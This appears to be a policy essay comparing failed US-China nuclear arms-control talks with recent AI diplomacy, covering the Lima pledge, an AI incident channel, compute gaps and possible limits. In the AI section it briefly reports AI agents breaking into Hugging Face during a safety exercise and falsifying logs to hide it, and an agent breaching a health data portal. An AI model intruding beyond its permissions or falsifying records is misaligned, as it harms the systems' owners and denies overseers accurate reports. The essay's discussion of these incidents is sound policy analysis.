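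Britain and France have long refused to join American and Russian reductions while those two arsenals remain so much larger. Both are American allies and use the same nuclear vocabulary, so their refusal suggests that a small arsenal is reason enough to reject numerical limits. It is a weaker reason for secrecy, since France said in 2020 that it had fewer than 300 warheads and Britain announced a ceiling of 260 the following year. Both rely mainly on submarines, and knowing how many warheads these carry does not help an attacker find them.

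China's weakness also does little to explain why it avoided measures that would have exposed almost nothing, such as an agreement with Washington on notice of missile launches. Gallagher denies that China cooperated because it had matched some American capability, and she applies her explanation of the test ban to Chinese arms control as a whole. But she wrote in 2019, when China was far from matching the American arsenal, so she could not have seen how rough equality would affect its willingness to cooperate.

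### Different ideas of danger

In a 2015 article, the Carnegie Endowment called nuclear glossaries a useful first step that could not remove misunderstandings "caused by divergent beliefs and analytical paradigms". Li Bin tries to identify those paradigms in his introduction to Li and Zhao's collection. American analysts, he writes, look for threats, usually from foreign enemies, and measure each one by its capability and intent. Chinese analysts look for "security challenges", or situations that could harm China. These may begin at home, and many do not involve armed force.

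Li's example is a nuclear weapon for destroying bunkers that the George W. Bush administration considered developing. Americans saw no reason for China to mind, because the research would cost little and the weapon was meant to deter countries that might acquire nuclear arms. Chinese experts objected strongly because they thought a new weapon designed for use in war would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, making China less safe even if nobody aimed the weapon at it. The two sides understood the weapon in the same way but disagreed about whether it was a danger to China.

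Li gives a similar account of missile defence. After Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, China started the 863 Plan, a national research programme to catch up with developed countries in advanced technology. Chinese scholars at the time most feared an American breakthrough that they would know nothing about. If he is right, an assurance about the number of American interceptors could not have relieved that fear.

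Li also explains why Chinese scholars often see what Americans call deterrence as coercion. Suppose a country seizes its neighbour's territory with conventional forces, then threatens to use nuclear weapons if the neighbour tries to take it back. The nuclear threat alone is deterrence because it preserves the status quo, but the invasion and the threat together are coercion because they force the neighbour to accept a loss. Chinese scholars tend to judge the whole sequence. In a dispute that has lasted decades, it can be impossible to agree on who changed the status quo first.

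A further difference, according to Gallagher, is that American realists rank military strength above economic and political strength, while the Chinese concept of "comprehensive national power" gives the three more equal weight. She used this to explain why China had kept military spending at about 2 per cent of its economy for three decades and had not built the larger nuclear force it could afford. The buildup that followed is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a deeply rooted idea of power should not lose its effect within a year or two.

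If such differences caused the failure, a China with as many warheads as the United States would still want pledges and political principles settled before numbers.

### The trouble with strategic culture

Scholars call a country's inherited ideas about the use of force its strategic culture. According to *Comparative Analysis of U.S. and Chinese Strategic Cultures*, Jack Snyder introduced the concept during the Cold War to warn that Soviet leaders would not always be rational about nuclear weapons in the way Americans expected. The same work contrasts a defensive Chinese culture with an offensive American one. Xi similarly says that the Chinese people have no gene for invading others.

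Alastair Iain Johnston, who also wrote the 1995 study of limited deterrence, tested the idea in *Cultural Realism* (1995) by comparing China's ancient military texts with the Ming dynasty's strategy against the Mongols between 1368 and 1644. He found a tradition that treats war as a fairly constant part of relations between states and violence as an effective way to deal with enemies. *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (Stevens 2026) also rejects the claim that China has been uniquely peaceful, and describes its strategic culture as defensive in strategy but offensive in tactics. *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics* (Ford 2016) likewise contrasts the official story of a peaceful culture with a more realist reading.

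If Johnston is right, Chinese and American officials share more assumptions than either side likes to think, and culture can explain only a small part of their failure to agree. A tradition that values military strength could also explain why China built more weapons once it could afford them. Chinese culture can therefore explain both the small force of 1990 and the silo fields of 2021, which makes it a poor guide to what China will do next. Scobell (2005), in *Strategic Culture and China*, warns that cultural explanations can become circular, with analysts inferring a country's culture from its actions and then using that culture to explain the same actions.

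Johnston (2023), in *Caveat Emptor*, describes another mistake, "maximum difference imaging", in which each side imagines the other as its opposite. He thinks American and Chinese observers are prone to it. NSI's summary of his talk mentions two common stereotypes, a hegemonic America and a China that excels at long-term thinking and deception. It also notes that any society probably contains several strategic cultures. China, for example, has two schools of thought on strategic stability, which disagree about the subject's most basic term.

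Li's argument withstands much of this criticism because he describes how analysts work and makes no claim about national character. He also says differences in military strength and security environment matter. But habits of analysis can change, as they did when Chinese specialists learned to discuss crisis stability in American terms.

### What Xi wants from a larger arsenal

Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, argues that the most important difference is between China's leaders and its nuclear experts. He writes that many experts accept the narrow meaning of strategic stability but the leaders never have, because to them a stable relationship is one in which Washington accepts Communist Party rule, coexists with China and respects its core interests. He thinks Xi expects a larger arsenal to push the United States towards such a relationship, although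 nobody in Beijing has explained how it would do so.

In Zhao's account, Xi took power in 2012 already expecting the United States to resist China's rise. That December he told the missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. He made it a full military service in 2015 and the next year called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's status as a great power. A plan from late 2020 called for building a high-level strategic deterrent. By March 2021, as relations with the West worsened, Xi was telling the armed forces to "accelerate" its construction. Zhao also cites a Wall Street Journal report in which a source close to Xi said an inferior nuclear force would only bring more American pressure.

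Zhao compares this with a decision Mao made in 1964. China could test its first device as soon as it was ready, or wait until it had made more progress towards a usable weapon. Waiting was safer, because a test would reveal the programme before China could retaliate. Mao tested early because he thought the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people" and wanted that effect quickly.

Zhao doubts, for several reasons, that American weapons caused the recent buildup. China did not greatly expand its force after Reagan's announcement in 1983 or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and American forces have improved only gradually since. Russia, which also worried about missile defences, responded mainly with new kinds of delivery system. Shortly before outsiders found the silos, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still arguing that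 China's deterrent was largely credible. And if Beijing was responding to American weapons, it could have said so to put pressure on Washington, but Chinese state media said the silos were windmills.

The last point is weaker than the others, because a country that feels vulnerable might also hide its new missiles until they are ready. Zhao himself thinks Beijing denied the buildup partly to buy time.

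Zhao also explains why nobody stopped the expansion. Under Xi, officials gain by exceeding what they think he wants and risk a great deal by questioning it. Chinese experts had a modest debate around 2016 about whether to expand the force, but Xi's preference made it irrelevant. Some senior civilians doubted the wisdom of building so many silos but eventually went quiet. Many other security specialists dismissed the foreign discovery of the silos as disinformation. Zhao compares this to China's zero-COVID policy, which public-health experts could not challenge because Xi had endorsed it.

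Xi's reasoning, as Zhao describes it, has an obvious weakness. The Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal, and it still faced sanctions, proxy wars and political pressure until it collapsed. Beijing might answer that a greater danger of war over Taiwan would at least make Washington more careful about official visits to the island. That argument is plausible, but it gives no way to calculate how many warheads China needs.

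Zhao's own evidence also suggests that a wish for status cannot explain the buildup without Xi's greater power, his fear of the United States and the money now available. Every paramount leader since Mao has connected nuclear weapons with national standing. In 1988 Deng Xiaoping said that China would not have had its influence without them, yet he kept the force small and put the economy first. Zhao has to infer Xi's motives from the wording of speeches, private conversations and a missile-force professor's account of internal remarks. And Beijing was avoiding official nuclear talks long before Xi took over. Zhao explains that earlier reluctance with the argument from weakness, that China feared revealing secrets to a stronger rival or being exploited by it.

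### Aims that no definition can reconcile

The two governments might also have failed to converge because they understood each other and disagreed. In Roberts's collection, Yao Yunzhu writes that after years of meetings the experts accepted, among other things, that both countries have to live with some mutual vulnerability. She lists extended deterrence and American missile defences in East Asia among the lasting differences. She adds that the participants had agreed nuclear weapons would have little or no role over Taiwan, but that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review revived Chinese concern about their use there.

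Zhao describes how each side judges the same act by who commits it. Washington thinks the option of nuclear escalation in a war over Taiwan is stabilising when the United States has it and destabilising when China does. The United States has kept forces for damage limitation for decades, but worries that China might acquire similar ones. Each government believes it would be defending the island's rightful status. If the American option makes Beijing hesitate, Washington sees that as stability, while Beijing sees it as coercion.

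China's demand for respect is also difficult to meet because its list of core interests has grown. They once meant sovereignty over Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2011 the official definition also covered China's political system and the conditions for its economic development. A US president who promised to respect all of these interests might also be promising to drop export controls and criticism of human rights abuses. China has not said what reassurance it would offer in return.

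Still, states with opposed aims can agree to limit their weapons, as Washington and Moscow did despite disagreeing about more of the world than Washington and Beijing do. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, yet China signed the test ban that September. If conflicting interests explain the failure, China's willingness to negotiate should change with American policy on Taiwan, alliances and missile defence, and much less with the number of Chinese warheads or the quality of glossaries of nuclear terms.

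### The predictions against the record

| Explanation | As the nuclear gap closes | Who should resist agreement | What China should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Interest in limits rises | Experts and leaders alike | Measures that expose little, then numbers once its force is secure |
| Culture | Little changes | Experts and leaders alike | Pledges and principles before numbers |
| Leadership politics | Interest depends on whether leaders feel Washington treats China as an equal | Leaders, whatever experts advise | Broad political declarations first |
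| Conflicting interests | Little changes unless American commitments do | Leaders, even if experts agree on terms | Agreements with countries that do not threaten its main interests |

The Chinese experts who came to favour official talks are the best evidence against a strong cultural explanation. They grew up in the same country as the leaders who rejected their advice, yet they learned the American concepts within a few years. Regular contact with Americans may have made them unusual, but that would still show that the differences can be unlearned. Zhao's account fits this episode well, and so does a conflict of interests, since experts can agree about vulnerability without being held responsible for the loss of Taiwan.

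The buildup most weakens the explanations that assumed China would stay restrained. It only partly tests the argument from weakness. The American advantage in stockpiled warheads has fallen from more than fifteen to one in 2020 to six to one. Over that period, China attended one round of consultations, suspended them, and then promised a dialogue at Shenzhen. China might be growing more interested in talks, but six to one is still a large gap, and China would have reason to wait if it expected to narrow it further. The speed of the buildup fits Zhao's account better than the others.

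China's signing of the test ban shows that a weaker China could still accept an unequal limit, although this one left its ability to retaliate intact. It also counts against a simple version of the cultural explanation, because China dropped its demand for a no-first-use promise and accepted a detailed, verified rule. Zhao would attribute the decision to the leaders of the time, who put the economy first and listened to weapons scientists who had met Western colleagues and favoured arms control.

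Russia is the most useful comparison because its arsenal is about seven times the size of China's. China has still exchanged no-first-use pledges and launch notices with Moscow, which suggests that being weaker does not make it refuse nuclear agreements. Conflicting interests best explain why China treats the two countries differently, because Russia, unlike the United States, does not protect Taiwan or Japan. But China and Russia have not agreed to limit their warheads, so the comparison cannot show whether China would accept a numerical limit with a stronger country it trusts.

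The record suggests that conflicting interests were the longest-lasting obstacle to agreement, and that weakness gave China good reason to refuse numbers and openness. Leadership politics best explains the pace of the buildup and the experts' loss of influence under Xi. Culture probably affected what China proposed more than whether it agreed. Even China's preference for settling principles first is not distinctively Chinese. Zhao notes that Washington and Moscow signed Basic Principles for their relations in 1972, the same year they agreed on their first limits on nuclear weapons.

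### Why the same facts fit several explanations

China's refusal to publish its warhead total could fit any of the four explanations, and outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone which one applies. A weak country gains from hiding its numbers. Chinese thinkers may consider intentions more informative than numbers. A fearful leader may tighten secrecy, and a government in a dispute over Taiwan may want to keep its opponent guessing.

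Most of the possible causes were present throughout the period. The United States was always much stronger, Taiwan was always in dispute, and Washington never offered to limit its missile defences. Because these conditions hardly varied, analysts cannot easily separate their effects. The effect of Xi's rise is also hard to isolate, because it coincided with much greater Chinese wealth and a more hostile American policy.

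The explanations also overlap. Li noted that China's National Security Commission, which Xi created in 2013, listed eleven kinds of security at its first meeting, from political and military to cultural and ecological. Li saw this as a development of a long-standing Chinese habit of treating security broadly. Zhao sees Xi's broad concept of security as evidence that Xi is preoccupied with protecting the regime. Both could be correct, since a leader who wants to put the party's survival first would find a broad concept convenient.

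Officials who act on one explanation risk making another come true. If Americans decide that Chinese culture or Xi's ambition rules out agreement, they have no reason to offer limits on missile defence, and China then has less reason to negotiate. Liu Chong, the Chinese participant in the 2024 Shanghai talks, thinks the differences are less fixed than that, and argues that partners, competitors or adversaries can all build a shared framework for analysing nuclear risks, as Washington and Moscow did.

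### Observations that would separate them

An American offer to limit Golden Dome would be the most revealing test, because Washington has never made such an offer. If China then agreed to discuss weapon numbers while Taiwan remained in dispute, its main objection had probably been the threat to its ability to retaliate. If China refused even after it had quieter submarines and reliable early warning, that would be strong evidence that something other than military weakness was holding it back.

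Offering China the New START ceiling on missiles and bombers would be an easier test of the cultural explanation, because China could accept it without removing any weapons. If it did so without first obtaining a no-first-use pledge or a statement of principles, the cultural explanation would lose much of its remaining force.

Taiwan is likely to provide an earlier test. If Trump approved a large arms sale and China continued the dialogue promised at Shenzhen, conflicting interests would look less decisive than they did in 2024. Another suspension would support the opposite conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because Beijing could use the sale as an excuse to leave talks it disliked for other reasons.

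Xi's motives will be harder to test while he remains in power. Washington adopted China's language about a constructive relationship in 2026, so if Xi mainly wanted respect, the buildup might now slow. But he might also conclude that the new missiles had produced that respect and order more. A change of leader would be more informative, though the Communist Party congress due in 2027 may not bring one. If a successor faced the same American forces and the same dispute over Taiwan but let the experts back into the discussion and cut the silo programme, Zhao's explanation would be hard to reject.

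## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The two governments started talking about AI much sooner than they had about nuclear weapons. American and Chinese defence officials first met to discuss nuclear strategy in 2008, more than forty years after China's first test. Officials met in Geneva to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, about eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT. Since then the two countries have agreed on a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and a sentence about nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed to limit what either may build.

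### Geneva and the pledge on nuclear use

Biden and Xi arranged the Geneva talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Americans sent a large delegation with high hopes. But four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed as academic the American concerns about AI systems escaping their operators' control.

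The White House said publicly that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the make-up of the delegations and want senior officials to attend with technical experts. Experts would help in discussing how to test a model, but they could not have decided whether American restrictions belonged on the agenda.

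Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these early talks modest. The best-known agreement of the period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' published accounts include this statement. China had suspended its nuclear consultations with the United States four months earlier, so it was willing to make a promise about nuclear weapons in a discussion of AI while refusing to hold arms control talks.

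Neither government gave up much by making the promise. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The Lima sentence is narrower because it covers only the decision. Suppose software that analyses satellite data reports a missile fifteen minutes from Beijing, and Chinese leaders have about eleven minutes to respond. If they order a launch because the software reports high confidence, humans have made the decision and China has kept its promise, even if the warning was false.

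A commentary from Tsinghua University argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that the two countries should look for red lines both can accept. One such red line might be a rule that leaders need evidence of an attack from a sensor whose data no AI system has interpreted. Neither government could easily verify the other's compliance, and China's no-first-use pledge is also hard to verify.

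### Two names for one dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The first session was in September, as part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the session.

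Diplomats and science officials had handled the Geneva talks. According to a commentary from Fudan University, AI moved to the trade teams because they already met often and had a fairly stable channel. The commentary also predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade matters such as export controls. The arrangement makes regular meetings more likely, but trade officials do not command either side's armed forces.

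After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts otherwise match closely. Both governments describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and promise a communication channel for incidents.

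The White House also wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not include this agreement. When asked about the term, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, and Beijing continued to use "AI".

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people in almost every field. Trump wants the term to replace "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an executive order to that effect, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If officials follow his usage, the two names for the dialogue cover the same subjects. If they follow the researchers' usage, the American name would exclude facial recognition, drones that choose their own targets and software that finds hidden missiles, and a government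 could refuse to discuss any of these by saying it was not super intelligence. The Chinese name covers all three, but it also allows subjects Washington may not want to discuss, such as poorer countries' access to the technology. For now this matters less than the dispute over "strategic stability", because neither government has tied its name for the dialogue to a concession from the other.

Their descriptions of the danger differ more. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *贝森特：美中在AI合作与竞争中须清醒认识彼此分歧* ("Bessent: the US and China must be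 clear-eyed about their differences on AI").

Trump showed less interest in the risks. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The day after the summit Trump told reporters, "What they want to do is stop our progress," according to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts*. In Geneva, American officials had worried about losing control of AI, and the Chinese had reportedly dismissed the subject. By September 2026 Xi was raising it himself, and Trump suspected an attempt to slow his country down, much as Chinese experts had long been suspicious of American arms-control proposals.

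### What the incident channel would report

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would count as one, and who would staff the line on each side.

Recent break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, suggest what the two governments might report to each other first. Nearly 700 agents using models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expects such unauthorised access to be a likely reason for one government to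 notify the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

If an American company's agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might suspect American intelligence. Washington could say it was an accident, but only if the company had noticed and told the government. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents, followed by an agreed threshold for telling each other. Beijing would also have to believe Washington's explanation, even though a spy agency that had been caught would have good reason to say the same thing.

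This is harder than giving notice of a missile test, because a government owns its missiles and knows the launch date, while an AI developer may discover an intrusion days after it began. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that competing private companies drive American AI development, so any arrangement has to involve more people. It adds that arms control mainly concerned threats between states, whereas AI can endanger both countries through criminals or systems that do not do what their makers intended. This shared danger gives Beijing and Washington a reason to cooperate even if they still suspect each other.

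VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent again described a direct channel for serious incidents in a speech on 10 November, but did not say whether it was working. The US and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI incident that looked like a military attack would probably need both channels, and the officials who run them work for different ministries.

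### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua. The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement between the leaders that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

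This would be broader than the Lima pledge, since it covers conventional war, but the evidence for it is weaker. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The only source is a treasury secretary's television interview, and Xi's published words were much more general. The agreement would also be easy to satisfy, because a general who approved an air campaign would count as a human "involved" even if software then chose every target.

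Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. He fears that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will simply follow the AI's advice. The nuclear talks had a similar weakness, as the two sides agreed fairly easily that nobody wanted an accidental war but found it much harder to agree on which forces or practices made one likely.

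The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News.

### China's proposals and its complaint about chips

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a month before the Woodside meeting. In it, China called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping them under human control, and giving developing countries a larger voice in an international body under the United Nations. China also opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

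In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it that autumn as a way to set rules and make AI a public good for all countries, according to the Greek news site Liberal. By July 2026 China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). The Trump administration has rejected international regulation of AI, so Washington is unlikely to join.

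In these proposals, as in its nuclear diplomacy, China asks for general principles and presents itself as a spokesman for developing countries. But the proposals also include testing by level of risk, which is close to what Bessent wants to discuss. The two countries could start by exchanging testing methods without either accepting the other's wider plans.

China's complaint about chips also has a nuclear precedent. After the September summit, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that "fairness" in the leaders' new formula included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which ran in a China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times. Chinese experts had long made a similar accusation about nuclear weapons, that the United States was seeking "absolute security". On the Chinese view, a country that withholds chips to keep its lead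 can hardly expect help in managing AI's risks. This argument is strongest as a reason for China to refuse to slow its development, but it is a weak reason to refuse to discuss accidents, which could hurt China whichever country makes the better chips.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety that week. China showed more restraint than it did in 2024, when it suspended the nuclear consultations, although a few days is too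 short a period to judge by.

Outside experts disagree about whether to include export controls in the US–China AI safety dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave them out and limit the dialogue to technical risks. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that the writer Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Triolo thinks that publicly describing China's progress as dependent on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Leaving chips out is probably the better way to start, because the two countries can discuss incidents without either making a concession. But that approach would not be enough for a larger agreement if China considers the chip controls its main grievance.

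### Unofficial talks and another glossary

Brookings and Tsinghua University began an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security in 2019, five years before the Geneva talks. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides. The participants discussed which areas should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and compiled a glossary of AI terms, as scientists from the two countries had done for nuclear terms.

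A glossary is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An American hearing a Chinese official mention AI *anquan* may think of a model that escapes control, when the official means a foreign cyberattack or a threat to political order. Even with a glossary, the two governments would have to decide which of those dangers to discuss.

Scientists reached a more definite agreement in a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao endorsed red lines stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. Participants in the unofficial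 nuclear talks never produced a comparable list. The scientists had an easier task, because they were naming behaviour that no government wanted, whereas the nuclear specialists were discussing weapons their governments already relied on. The red lines are not binding, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will obey the one on cyberattacks.

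In October 2025, delegations of business and policy specialists from both countries agreed more generally that AI posed systemic risks no country could handle alone, according to a document from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). They also thought expert negotiations might ease disputes over tariffs and the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that face export restrictions.

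Chinese AI experts have so far fared better than the nuclear experts, whose support for official talks the leadership rejected. According to *China US launch AI dialogue*, by the newsletter aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of official AI talks in January 2026, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks the following month. Xi agreed to a dialogue in May. The newsletter also reports that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI safety as a shared challenge just before the May summit. The experts may therefore have been advising a leadership that had already made up its mind.

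## Whether near-parity in AI gives China a reason to accept limits

If China refused numerical nuclear limits because it was much weaker than the United States, it should find limits easier to accept in a field where it is nearly equal. AI may be such a field, since the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones. But the two countries are close only in what their models can do. The United States has far more computing power, so a limit on computing power would affect China very differently from a limit on models.

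### How near the two countries are

Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. From 2023 to December 2025, every top-scoring model was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

For 2026, Epoch AI instead compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January the best open models have been four months behind on average. This gap is not the same as China's lag behind the United States. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but OpenAI has also released open models, and the Chinese company Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. Companies in both countries may also have stronger models that they have not released.

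The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In April 2026, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind US models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two models on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found them four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models in most of 2025. UK AISI cautioned that the result is not evidence about other abilities, and that open models might not repeat the large jumps two American models had made in April. In a later joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, attacked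 a simulated company network and completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. By October the best open model was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The gap looks negligible by other measures. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), it "has effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 per cent in March. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 3 per cent in October, as The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported. Four days later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that this was the lowest on record.

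Percentage scores can hide a large difference between two models when both are near the top of a test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of school competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On a harder test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview scored 57. Measuring the lag in months is more informative, though the result also depends on which tests the evaluator chooses.

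The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Other estimates use different methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States 75 per cent of the performance of the machines it counted and China 15 per cent, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead at roughly 16 to one.

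China also makes few advanced chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and to stay three to four years behind in chip performance until at least 2030. China's main advantage is energy. It has produced more than the United States since 2010, according to TIME, so it could power many more chips if it had them.

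China trails the United States in AI deployment but still has a large user base. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Revenue understates China's reach, however, because people all over the world use its open models without paying for them.

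China's lag in models may now be growing. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, the training of a model on a better model's answers. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The nine-month estimate comes from a trade publication and starts from a figure for open models.

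### Who gains from a freeze, a ceiling or a ban

Whether a limit is fair to the weaker side depends on the kind of limit. A freeze keeps both countries at their current levels, an equal ceiling gives them the same maximum, and a ban prohibits both from doing a particular thing.

| Limit | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | The United States keeps 3,700 stockpiled warheads and China 620 | The United States keeps about seven times China's computing power |
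| Equal ceiling | At 1,000 warheads each, the United States gives up 2,700 and China may add 380 | If neither may build a model better than today's best, China may catch up and the United States must wait |
| Ban on an activity | A test ban costs more to the country that has tested less | A ban on distillation costs China more, and a ban on AI systems improving themselves may cost the United States more |

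Both freezes preserve an American lead. If China waits, it can expect a better ratio in warheads but may get a worse one in computing power. Suppose the United States has 72 units of computing power and China has 10, and that over the next year the United States adds 95 and China adds five. The American lead would grow from about seven to one to about eleven to one. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, so even a short delay could noticeably change the ratio.

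Beijing may disagree, because a freeze on chips would give up any hope that Washington will relax its controls on chip sales or that Huawei will catch up after 2030. A freeze also would not stop models from improving, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. DeepSeek has done this well, but the side with seven times as many chips could test seven times as many ideas for doing so.

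An equal ceiling on capability would suit China better. If the ceiling were set at the level of today's best American model, Chinese companies would reach it in about seven months at their usual pace, though they might take longer without newer American models to learn from. Once they reached it, the American lead in quality would be gone, but the United States could still run about seven copies of such a model for every Chinese one. That would be a considerable advantage if each copy did the work of one programmer or intelligence analyst.

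A ceiling would therefore reduce the American lead without ending it, so Washington would probably resist it. A ceiling at China's present level would be even harder for Washington to accept, because American companies would have to withdraw products that people already use. Such a proposal would resemble Fu Cong's 2020 offer to join nuclear talks once the United States had cut its stockpile to China's size.

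Bans are the limits most likely to suit both countries, provided that neither relies on the banned activity. Neither government is known to want software to order a nuclear launch, so they were able to promise at Lima to leave that decision to humans. Bans on distillation or self-improving AI would affect the two countries less equally. The Decoder reports an American allegation that Chinese developers distil American models, and some Americans see self-improving AI as a way to extend their country's lead. The two governments might trade one ban for the other, but each would give up something it could use to win the race.

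### Reasons for China to want limits

Chinese experts feared that nuclear limits would make American superiority permanent. Limiting AI models to roughly today's level would carry less of that risk, because American models are only months ahead.

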